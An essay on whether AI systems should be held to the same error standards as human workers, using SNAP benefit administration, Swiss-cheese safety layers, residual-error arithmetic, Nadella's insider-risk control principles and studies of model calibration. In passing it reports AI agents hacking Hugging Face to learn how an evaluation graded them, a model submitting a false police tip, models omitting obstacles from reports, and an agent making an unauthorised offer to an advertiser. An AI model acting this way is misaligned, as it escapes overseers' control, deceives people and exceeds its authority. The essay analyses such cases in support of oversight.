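# Whether to Trust AI Systems Like Fallible People Under Checks or Hold Them to Stricter Standards

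## How do organisations get reliable work from people who make mistakes?

Organisations expect their employees to make mistakes and plan for them. Banks, hospitals and benefit offices limit what each employee may do, have colleagues review the work, audit samples of it and hear appeals from the people it affects. AI systems now do some of the same work and also make mistakes. One option is to treat them much like staff, accepting that they will err and putting checks around them. Another is to hold an AI system to a stricter standard than a person before anyone relies on it.

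Roughly 36 million people receive benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main food-aid programme in the United States. State employees decide who qualifies and for how much. Suppose a clerk and an AI system process the same thousand claims, and each gets fifty wrong. Should the state treat the two alike?

The government already measures how well the clerks do. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the programme, put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in over- and underpayments (USDA, 2026). The rate compares the amount a household received with the amount due to it, according to *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate*, a guide from the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA, 2026). It is therefore not the share of claims that were wrong, and it leaves out eligible families whom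 a state wrongly turned away. The record on denials looks worse. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that states handled nearly half of food-aid denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. The federal government tolerates some payment error, but a state with a rate of 6% or more must send USDA a plan to address the root causes, and under a recent law most such states will eventually pay 5% to 15% of the benefits themselves.

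That law has pushed states towards software. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI tools that look for likely errors in SNAP cases. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, reviews each case before a specialist approves it. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than nine dollars a case. State officials say the specialist remains responsible for every decision. They have not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases.

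The ACLU of Michigan, a civil-liberties group, wants to know what evidence the state has that its AI tool for assessing SNAP payments works, and whether the tool errs more on complicated applications or on those from second-language speakers, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates in other states have similar worries and warn that there is little evidence of safeguards. By Blake's account, an earlier Michigan system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years, and when the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, 93% involved no fraud.

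### Error-tolerance and the stricter standard

Error-tolerance is the policy of accepting that a worker or system will make mistakes and relying on checks to catch, limit and correct them. Benefit offices routinely apply it to clerks. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) would extend much of this policy to AI. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, they argue that engineers should borrow principles from the study of human organisations and adapt them to how AI systems behave.

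People who want a stricter standard for AI may be asking for any of three things, and arguments go wrong when people have different ones in mind.

- **Fewer errors.** The AI system must get a smaller share of cases wrong than the people who do the job now. The demand needs a human benchmark, meaning the measured error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. SNAP's 10.62% is a start on one, although it would not serve for a tool that also turns people away.
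- **More evidence before use.** The system may err as often as a clerk, but the agency must show how often before it goes live. The ACLU's questions are of this kind. Ho and colleagues make a related demand that covers both sorts of worker: agencies need benchmarks that tell them whether a person or an automated system carries the greater risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit.
- **Proof of each output.** Nobody acts on a result until something has established that this particular result is right. A second program can recompute a benefit amount from a household's recorded income. No program can prove in the same way that the household reported its income truthfully.

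A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, an untested tool might err half as often as the clerks, but an agency would have no way to know. Demands for evidence or proof are demands for verification, which means establishing that a system meets a stated standard, or that an output is right, before relying on it.

What needs checking also depends on what the AI system can do. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote one by one. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text, such as a summary of an application or an opinion on whether the applicant qualifies. The model only produces the text, and a person or another program has to act on it.

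An AI agent is a model that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as a database, an email account or payment software. An agent working on a claim might look up wage records, write to the employer and then change the payment. It can therefore act on a mistake before anyone has seen it.

### What each control is for

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, also sets the rules on internal checks for federal agencies. A control system that meets GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* gives "reasonable assurance, not absolute assurance" that an agency will achieve its objectives. GAO says no design can do better, for reasons including human error, collusion between employees, and managers overriding the controls. It distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an error before it takes effect, from detective controls,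 which find it afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first because it generally costs less.

*Limited permissions* reduce the damage a mistake can do. Security specialists use the term least privilege for the rule that access should go no higher than the task requires. For example, if a clerk can approve payments only up to a set sum, a mistyped figure cannot lead them to approve a ruinous one. The federal security catalogue, as reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6*, already applies the rule to software processes as well as staff, so nobody has to invent this control for AI.

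*Separation of duties* mainly guards against dishonesty. GAO wants different people to authorise a transaction, record it, review it and handle the money, so that no single employee controls every step and an embezzler needs an accomplice. Honest errors also become easier to spot because several people see the work. GAO concedes that two employees who cooperate can defeat the arrangement.

Double-entry bookkeeping catches recording errors. The bookkeeper enters each transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, so total debits must equal total credits. If someone types 540 for 450 on only one side, the totals will differ. The method misses payments that nobody recorded and wrong amounts entered on both sides. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a 2025 Schneier on Security essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, lists it among safeguards suited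 to particular human failings. Its other examples include casinos rotating their dealers, because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff counting surgical instruments so that none is left inside the patient.

In a *second review*, a colleague or supervisor looks at the case before the decision takes effect, to catch errors of judgement such as a misread rule or an overlooked document. Each review takes staff time, so organisations often save it for the cases that matter most; GAO suggests approval from several levels for riskier transactions.

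*Audit by sample* is cheaper than checking every case. In SNAP, state agencies pick households at random every month, interview them and work out what they should have received (USDA, 2023). They review about 50,000 cases a year nationwide, and USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* reports that federal staff review about half of these again. The audit does nothing for a family whose wrongly decided case falls outside the sample, but it gives the state an error rate and shows which mistakes keep recurring, so the state can change a form or procedure for everyone.

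*Appeal* involves the claimant, the one person who knows the facts of the case and has a reason to complain. It can catch the wrongful denials that the SNAP payment error rate leaves out. It does little about overpayments, since few people appeal against a mistake in their favour. It also depends on the office telling claimants what it decided and why. The figure from Ho and colleagues on inadequate notice is therefore troubling, since claimants can hardly contest a denial without knowing the reason for it.

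*Training and dismissal* aim to change the worker rather than correct the individual case. Training helps with errors that come from ignorance. Dismissal, or the threat of it, is meant for carelessness, dishonesty and incompetence that training has not cured, but it may prevent fewer errors than managers like to think. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article on safety in medicine, cites a finding from aircraft maintenance, where investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless, so firing the people at fault would not address most of those lapses.

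### Why several imperfect checks can be enough

Reason, a psychologist, used that figure to argue against what he called the person approach, which means tracing errors to forgetful or negligent individuals and responding with blame, retraining and more written procedures. Under the system approach he preferred, people expect errors even in the best organisations and, after an accident, ask how the defences failed.

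His picture of those defences is known as the Swiss cheese model. Each layer of defence, such as an alarm, a procedure or a supervisor, is a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them.

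Reason gave two sources for the holes. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the work, like the operators at Chernobyl who switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm so unreliable that everyone ignores it, come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and may lie dormant for years. Nobody can foresee the exact form of the next slip, but an organisation can look for its latent conditions and remove them before anything goes wrong.

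Reason pointed to US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, where researchers had found low rates of incidents and almost no catastrophic failures over several years of demanding work. Staff there expect to make errors and train to recognise and recover from them. This is decent evidence that fallible staff can achieve a very good record. It is weaker evidence about why, since the researchers chose these organisations for their success and did not remove one layer of protection at a time to see the effect.

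The model is also hard to apply. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 professionals, most of them in healthcare quality, who said they knew it well. Asked how to make care safer using the model's image, 89% chose plugging a hole, and only 32% chose adding a slice, meaning another layer of defence. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures are rough, but most of them did not choose to add a layer, even though having several layers is what makes the defences strong.

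### The arithmetic of checking

That power is a matter of multiplication. The error rate is the share of cases that the worker gets wrong, and the catch rate is the share of those errors that a check detects. If someone puts right every error the check detects, what remains is the residual error:

residual error = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If a clerk gets 5% of claims wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 0.5% of claims stay wrong. A second, independent check with the same catch rate reduces that to 0.05%, or one claim in two thousand, even though each check misses one error in ten.

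The multiplication holds only if the checks fail independently, so that the second check still catches 90% of the errors that got past the first. Those errors may well be the hard ones. If the second check catches only half of them, 0.25% of claims stay wrong, five times the figure that multiplication gives. If it misses exactly the errors that the first check missed, the error rate stays at 0.5% and the second check adds nothing. Reason warned that mishaps are far from random and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, although Perneger describes the holes in the cheese as opening and closing at random. For example, an ambiguous sentence in the eligibility manual can mislead the clerk, the reviewer and the auditor.

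Checks also raise false alarms, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong claims also flags 10% of the correct ones. Out of a thousand claims, 50 are wrong, and the reviewer flags 45 of those along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. About two in three flags are then mistaken, and each mistaken flag may delay a family's food money. Without Michigan's figure for wrong flags, outsiders cannot tell whether MiCARA does better or worse.

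A low residual error can still add up to a great deal of harm:

expected harm = volume × residual error × cost per error

An office that decides 100,000 claims a year with one check leaves 500 of them wrong. At an average cost of $300 per error, that is $150,000. Suppose an AI system decides ten million claims across many states, with the same initial 5% error rate and two independent checks. Its error rate after checks is ten times lower than the office's, but 5,000 claims still come out wrong, at a cost of $1.5 million. Clerks with a single check would have got 50,000 of the ten million wrong, so the total alone doesn't count against the AI system. However, an error rate that is acceptable in one office may be too high for a system that serves the whole country.

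The controls affect different parts of this product. Training lowers the error rate, and review increases the share of errors caught. Limited permissions and quick appeals reduce the harm from each error. A family that gets its benefits back within a week loses much less than one that waits a year.

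## Can controls made for people make fallible AI acceptable?

The case for treating AI systems like staff can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. People make mistakes at work, however careful and well trained they are.
2. Controls such as limited permissions, review, audit and appeal bring the residual error down to a level that organisations accept.
3. The same controls catch and limit the mistakes of AI systems about as well.
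4. Work with a similar residual error is equally acceptable whether a person or a machine did it.

*Conclusion:* an AI system that errs about as often as people do, and works under the same controls, is acceptable.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is true of some workplaces, but states mishandled nearly half of food-aid denials in 2023 despite review and appeal, so an organisation may be tolerating more error than it should. Premise 4 is partly a moral claim, and anyone who thinks machines ought to do better than people will reject it. It also assumes that AI systems and people handle similar volumes of work and that their errors do similar harm. Premise 3 is a factual claim about what controls can do, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on it.

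### Models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gives the fullest recent statement of the case in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). Microsoft sells AI to businesses, so it benefits if they find a safe way to use it. The essay appeared after the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents. In one, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026).

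In corporate security, an insider risk is the danger from someone who already has legitimate access. Nadella proposes treating every advanced model as an insider risk. He assumes only that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, not that models are malicious. Companies have decades of practice managing this risk in people by verifying their identity, limiting their privileges, logging what they do and setting boundaries on what they can reach.

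Nadella wants these controls to sit outside the model. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code, but nobody can yet trace a model's output to particular training data or settings in that way. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, and Nadella calls access to it non-negotiable, but that reasoning may not match whatever produced the answer. A second model can check the first, but the second may be opaque too. He therefore relies on a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to evade or alter whatever enforces its permissions. For example, an agent may misapply an instruction never to pay out more than $500, and an attacker may override it, but a payment system that rejects larger sums will do so whatever the agent sends it.

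Nadella lists seven principles, most of which have a rough counterpart among the controls on staff.

| Principle | What it requires | Nearest control on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | No important outcome depends on one model, and no model verifies its own work | Separation of duties, second review |
| Observe everything | Every meaningful action leaves tamper-proof evidence that people can read | Audit trail |
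| Verifiability | The company continually tests the whole system, including failures, attacks and unusual cases | Drills and spot checks |
| Independent controls | The company using the model decides what it can access and do | Limited permissions |
| Independent auditability | The evidence for an audit does not come from the model under audit | External audit |
| Containment | The company assumes the model is compromised, and an authorised person can stop it mid-task | Suspension of an employee under suspicion |
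| Incident disclosure | The company promptly tells the people affected and shares the lessons with the industry | Accident reporting |

Some of Nadella's principles are stricter than the controls employers place on people. A benefits office, for example, does not assume from a clerk's first day that the clerk is working for a criminal. Nadella concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets a company trust its model the least, which is very different from treating the model as a colleague. He also gives no error rates. His principles would limit the damage from an agent that exceeds its permissions, but an agent can stay within its permissions and still decide a claim wrongly.

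Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who work on AI at Princeton, come to a similar position from a broader view of the technology. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, likens AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply this thinking to an episode in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They think extra money would do more good if spent on control, which restricts what an agent can do, than on alignment, which tries to give it the right aims.

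They say known control methods would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They also say control is not a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They admit they were too confident in their earlier essay that companies would take basic precautions. This is a problem for premise 3, because a control can't catch anything unless the company turns it on.

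### Controls that depend on the worker

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguish between what carries over from human organisations to AI agents and what does not. Organisations can extend some existing controls to agents without reinventing them, including limited permissions, audit trails, checks on suppliers and the rule that nobody may both initiate and approve an important action.

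Other practices depend on traits of human workers that AI agents lack. Human oversight depends on work moving at a human pace, but a failure can spread through a system of agents before anyone can intervene, and reviewers may get more alerts than they can handle. Employers also rely on their staff to think independently, but a company may run many copies of one agent that all share a flaw. Finally, dismissal does not deter an agent, whose identity may last only as long as its task. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable person to be accountable for each agent, as a manager is for a team.

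Losing the threat of dismissal may matter little if most lapses are as blameless as those Reason described in aircraft maintenance.

Some controls would still work if nobody knew who or what had done the job, including spending limits, appeals by claimants and random audits. Random audits would work because choosing cases by chance gives a fair estimate of the error rate wherever the errors fall. But offices also depend on clerks to ask for help when they are unsure, and on supervisors to know which cases deserve a closer look.

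Schneier and Sanders doubt that these habits will work on AI. In their Schneier on Security essay, they argue that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others, and is likely to answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus. They argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times and across all subjects, so a model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to make a calculus mistake. They add that models sound just as confident when they are wrong.

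The difference matters when reviewers cannot read everything. Suppose a clerk gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a supervisor has time to review 100 and spots 90% of the errors in them. If the clerk hands over the 100 claims they feel least sure about, and these include 40 of the errors, the supervisor catches 36. That is 72% of all the errors, and it cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.4%.

Now suppose an AI system also gets 50 claims wrong, but the errors could be in any of the claims and its confidence doesn't help locate them. Any 100 claims the supervisor checks will contain about five errors, and the supervisor will catch four or five of them. The error rate after checking is still over 4.5%, more than three times the clerk's, even though the system errs as often as the clerk and the supervisor works just as hard.

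### Does a model's confidence reveal its errors?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it gives 80% confidence. It *discriminates* well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

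A supervisor choosing which cases to read mainly needs discrimination, meaning that the model reports lower confidence when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. It may be badly overconfident, but a supervisor who sorts the cases by confidence will find all the errors together.

Some recent studies found models' confidence to be about as unreliable as Schneier and Sanders would expect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in their answers was largely independent of whether the answers were right. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell an author's age from a piece of writing. For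 five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the models were wrong. With three of those five, an office that sent only low-confidence answers to human reviewers would steer the reviewers away from the errors. However, this was a single narrow task, and one of the three models was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs. When the evidence for an answer was buried, the models gave 167 wrong answers that included a numerical confidence, and in 120 of these (72%) the confidence was above 80 out of 100. The share drops to about half under a provisional rescoring that counts fewer answers as wrong. Even 72% does not prove that confidence was useless, since the models may have reported still higher confidence when they were right.

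Newer models do better on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models it tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while July's leading models were nearly calibrated. The July models also showed a wider gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers, of up to 12.4 points, compared with 7.8 for the best June model.

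*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and scored them on the average squared gap between their stated confidence and the result, which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Two models beat the human tester. Several others did worse than a calibrated-random baseline, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

On very hard problems, a badly overconfident model's estimates of its own success can still be somewhat informative. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It was far too optimistic overall, but it tended to assign higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled.

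So we can no longer safely say that AI systems in general are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, though some are on some tasks. An office that wants to use a model's confidence to decide which claims get a second look will have to measure how well this works on its own claims, with the model it intends to use.

Reviewers also rely on staff to report obstacles. A clerk who cannot open the wage records will usually say so. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A log kept outside the model that records every file it fails to open would be more reliable than extra instructions.

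### Agents as colleagues

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do a job and stay within its limits. Each agent spent a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, receiving emails, chat messages and calendar entries from colleagues played by other language models. The 100 tasks were technically easy, and the hard part was knowing whose approval the agent needed, what it could tell a customer and when to wait. Each agent attempted each task three times and passed only if it met every check.

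In one task the agent is a TV programming director on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning setting, rebuilt the schedule and told the right people. But in two of its three attempts it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of these it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

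Overall, this agent solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% all three times. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks rather than spread randomly across them. It succeeded in 68.2% of single attempts, so if its failures had fallen purely by chance, it would have solved about 97% of tasks at least once and about 32% all three times.

The errors were also concentrated in particular kinds of work. Averaged over eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks but only 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness that were difficult because they involved dealing with other people. Reid and colleagues describe such uneven ability as "jagged". A supervisor may not think to look for errors where they cluster. On tasks with both technical and organisational checks, the strongest agents passed every technical check in 79% of their failed runs,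 so a manager who looked only at the technical work would have missed those failures.

More capable models may not be more discreet either. More reasoning reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. A model's score on a broad index of capability had little to do with how well it protected confidential information, though this result is tentative because it rests on just 36 checks.

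Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same job as the AI agents, some of the time with an AI assistant. The average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than the professionals on technical checks and roughly the same on discretion. This is not a fair human benchmark, because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran at eight times normal speed. The researchers also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so the scores do not show how often an agent would make mistakes in ordinary work.

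The advertising offer shows the limits of familiar controls. An end-of-day audit would find it too late. Limited permissions would not easily stop it either, because a programming director has to write to advertisers, and a rule about who may receive email would allow an unauthorised offer as well as a schedule update. The station could hold every message to an advertiser until someone approves it, but then it would be paying for human review again.

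### Rebuilding the controls

A defender of the argument can reply that organisations once had to invent their controls for people and can invent new ones for AI. Schneier and Sanders agree, and in their Schneier on Security essay they suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, by penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily, and building checks for the unfamiliar ones that remain. One such check, which employees would not tolerate, is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers.

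CoworkerBench gives a rough idea of how often repeating a task could expose an AI agent's errors. On 34% of the tasks, the best agent succeeded in some of its three attempts and failed in others, so a reviewer who compared the attempts might notice a problem. On another 16%, it failed all three times. If it made the same mistake each time, comparing the attempts would not reveal it.

Xian and colleagues look, as Reason did, to organisations with exceptional safety records in dangerous work. Staff there prepare to recover from errors, pay close attention to possible failures, resist simple explanations and keep track of front-line work. In a crisis they defer to whoever knows most rather than to the most senior person. Xian and colleagues suggest ways to engineer some of these practices into AI systems. For example, resisting simple explanations becomes a rule that a coding agent must run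 its code before committing a change, and paying attention to failure becomes a training scheme that gives the highest reward only when the whole program works.

They do not think a system of agents can simply copy a human organisation, partly because agents do not reliably keep to their assigned roles in long exchanges. They count an organisational principle as constructive only if the system performs better with it than with a baseline principle, on average over a set of tasks. They call their own proposals preliminary, and the proposals still need to be tested this way.

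AI systems do make this sort of testing easier, because an office can put them through more of it than it could reasonably expect of a new clerk. Before an agent goes live, the office could run it on a thousand claims whose correct outcomes are already known and see which mistakes the reviewers catch. The office could repeat the test after every update.

This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it accepts one of the stricter demands, more evidence before use, at least for the controls. Premise 3 was attractive because the controls already existed and had a record of working on people. A new control has no such record, so somebody has to measure its catch rate before anyone relies on it.

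### What the argument needs

A weaker version of premise 3 can be true: the controls around a particular AI system catch and limit its mistakes about as well as existing controls catch people's. This is the case only if several conditions are met.

1. Somebody has measured how many of the system's own errors the controls catch, on the work it will actually do, and repeats the measurement when the model changes.
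2. The controls do not rely on the system to report its doubts or obstacles, unless tests on similar cases show that its reports are dependable.
3. A check comes before any step that nobody can undo, such as an offer to a customer.
4. The errors are independent enough for layers of checking to work. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and a model that reviews them may miss it.
5. Human reviewers have time to examine what reaches them.
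6. The organisation keeps the controls switched on, and a named person answers for the system.

Michigan's food-aid tool, MiCARA, appears to meet the third condition because a specialist approves each case. It is unclear whether it meets the first, because its rate of wrong flags has not been disclosed. The agent that emailed the advertiser fails the third condition, however good the rest of its work was.

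## Is it consistent to allow a machine fewer errors than a person?

Many people would accept fewer mistakes from an AI system than from a clerk, even if controls caught both kinds equally well. They reject premise 4 of the argument for treating AI like staff, that similar levels of error left after checking are equally acceptable whether a person or a machine did the work. Whether this is inconsistent depends on their reasons.

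### What people demand

Some of the best evidence comes from Swedish medicine. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public. It described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain to refer, doing the same for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Respondents read how well people do each task now, then gave the largest number of cases they would let an AI system miss or refer needlessly. Replies came from 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public. The answers for chest pain were:

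| | Nurse now | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, per 100 true emergencies | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred needlessly, per 100 patients who need no referral | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The pattern was similar for sore throats and ECGs, and both groups wanted AI to be more accurate than people on all three tasks.

Respondents wanted fewer missed emergencies and fewer needless referrals, but a system can often reduce one only by increasing the other. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson says it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease, because it can label everyone as sick. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*, when the system caught 97.6% of heart attacks, it could rule one out for only 14% of 5,031 patients. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute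 myocardial infarction*, which pools the results of many studies, found that AI correctly cleared 96% of patients without a heart attack but missed about one in ten of those having one.

"Fewer errors" can be ambiguous when some errors matter more than others. *Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing* describes a system for sorting eye emergencies that recognised 94.5% of urgent cases, while nurses recognised 96.4% on the same data. The system correctly identified 42.4% of non-urgent cases, compared with the nurses' 25.1%. If 100 of 1,000 patients needed urgent care, the system would, at these rates, miss about two more urgent cases than the nurses and raise about 156 fewer false alarms. It would make far fewer errors in total, but the review does not count this as an overall advantage, because missing an urgent case matters most.

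An earlier poll, reported in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023), asked about people as well as AI. A Copenhagen hospital had started using an AI program to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and the program got the first patient wrong. The researchers asked their colleagues in the radiology department how often people, and then AI models, may make mistakes on this task. On average, the 44 staff in the analysis would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. Earlier research had found that people disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of such X-rays, and that this program had an error rate of 13%. The staff would therefore accept roughly the error rate that people already have, but reject a program with a similar one.

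This was an informal poll at a morning meeting, and the researchers left out one person who said they would accept an 80% error rate from AI. Including that answer would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

Some people care less about who or what makes the decision. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* had people with an eye disease rank different ways of deciding on their treatment. The error rate and the presence of a second check mattered much more to them than whether a human or an AI system decided, and they hardly minded whether the checker was human.

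A hospital can learn from surveys like these what its patients and staff are likely to put up with, which it needs to know before buying anything. The surveys do not show what people ought to accept. Arvidsson and colleagues compare what nurses achieve with what people want from AI, but someone who wants an AI system to catch 95 emergencies out of 100 may want the same from nurses. Respondents can also ask for more accuracy in a questionnaire without giving anything up.

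*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) found that people set different standards of accuracy for AI at work and in their personal lives, but could not establish why. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist because, they said, people make mistakes and technology is supposed to work. Human fallibility is a good reason not to blame a tired radiologist, but a missed cancer does the patient the same harm whether a person or a machine misses it. Two of the women had a different worry, that an AI system might repeat the same error across many patients. That could justify a stricter standard, because the error would harm more people.

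### Is it a double standard?

Philosophers first had this argument about transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worried that people were holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. An official who explains a decision gives reasons, which may be after-the-fact rationalisations, rather than an account of what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought AI systems could give comparable explanations, such as which factors counted most. They feared that demanding more would keep AI out of the fields where it could do the most good.

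Some philosophers reply that engineers can inspect and change a program's design, which nobody can do with an official's brain. When a Boeing 737 Max crashed and killed 189 people, it mattered that the plane's stability software had relied heavily on a single sensor. Engineers could not have learned what to fix from an account of what the software "believed".

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, thinks AI systems should be more transparent than people, and does not dispute that they may already be as transparent. Human thought processes are hidden, but they are similar across people and change slowly, so we know roughly how people go wrong. AI systems vary more, change quickly and may go wrong in ways nobody knows to look for, including new forms of discrimination. Hill adds that if there were people like this, we should not entrust our decisions to them either.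 It is therefore consistent to hold AI to stricter requirements, because the same rule applies to both and AI is less predictable.

Hill's argument suggests testing any stricter demand by asking whether we would make it of a person whose work had the same feature. Demands based on unfamiliarity pass this test, because we would want a good deal of evidence before relying on a stranger who thought in ways we did not understand. But this only supports requiring more evidence before use. Once a system has a long enough record to show how it errs and how badly, its unfamiliarity is no longer much of a reason to demand fewer errors from it than from people.

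*Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) moved the debate on to accuracy. It argues, unusually, that hospitals may sometimes accept less accuracy from AI than from clinicians, because a cheaper system frees money for other patients and a faster one can save people who would otherwise be treated too late.

Their example involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians assess 100 patients and get 90 right, with five missed cases and five false alarms. An AI system makes twice as many errors of each kind but answers earlier. Fifteen of the clinicians' patients die, five because their sepsis is missed and ten because it is correctly diagnosed too late. The AI system's ten missed patients die, but everyone it correctly diagnoses is treated in time. The example shows that a less accurate decision-maker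 can be safer, though the numbers are invented and the argument works only if delay is very dangerous and unnecessary treatment is fairly harmless.

### What a stricter standard costs

The case for parity is simplest when the AI system is more accurate than the people it would replace. Suppose that, after all checks, clerks leave 5% of claims wrong and an AI system leaves 4% wrong, and that its errors do no more harm than theirs. An office that decides 100,000 claims a year and keeps its clerks will get 1,000 more claims wrong each year than it needs to. In general:

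yearly cost of waiting = volume × (human residual error − AI residual error) × cost per error

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes the best-known calculation of this kind, a model of driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy institute. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in the US in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles travelled after 40 years. In another scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and reach the same share of miles in 30 years. By 2070, early release has saved 1.1 million lives and late release 580,000.

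Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over the long term in all of them. Early release also saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, according to passages of their report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded a driverless-car company, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the work.

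The argument for early release is stronger if cars improve faster once many of them are on the road, as Kalra and Groves expect. But not all AI products learn from use. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that medical AI devices approved by the US regulator are usually locked, so they read the same X-ray the same way on day 100 as on day one.

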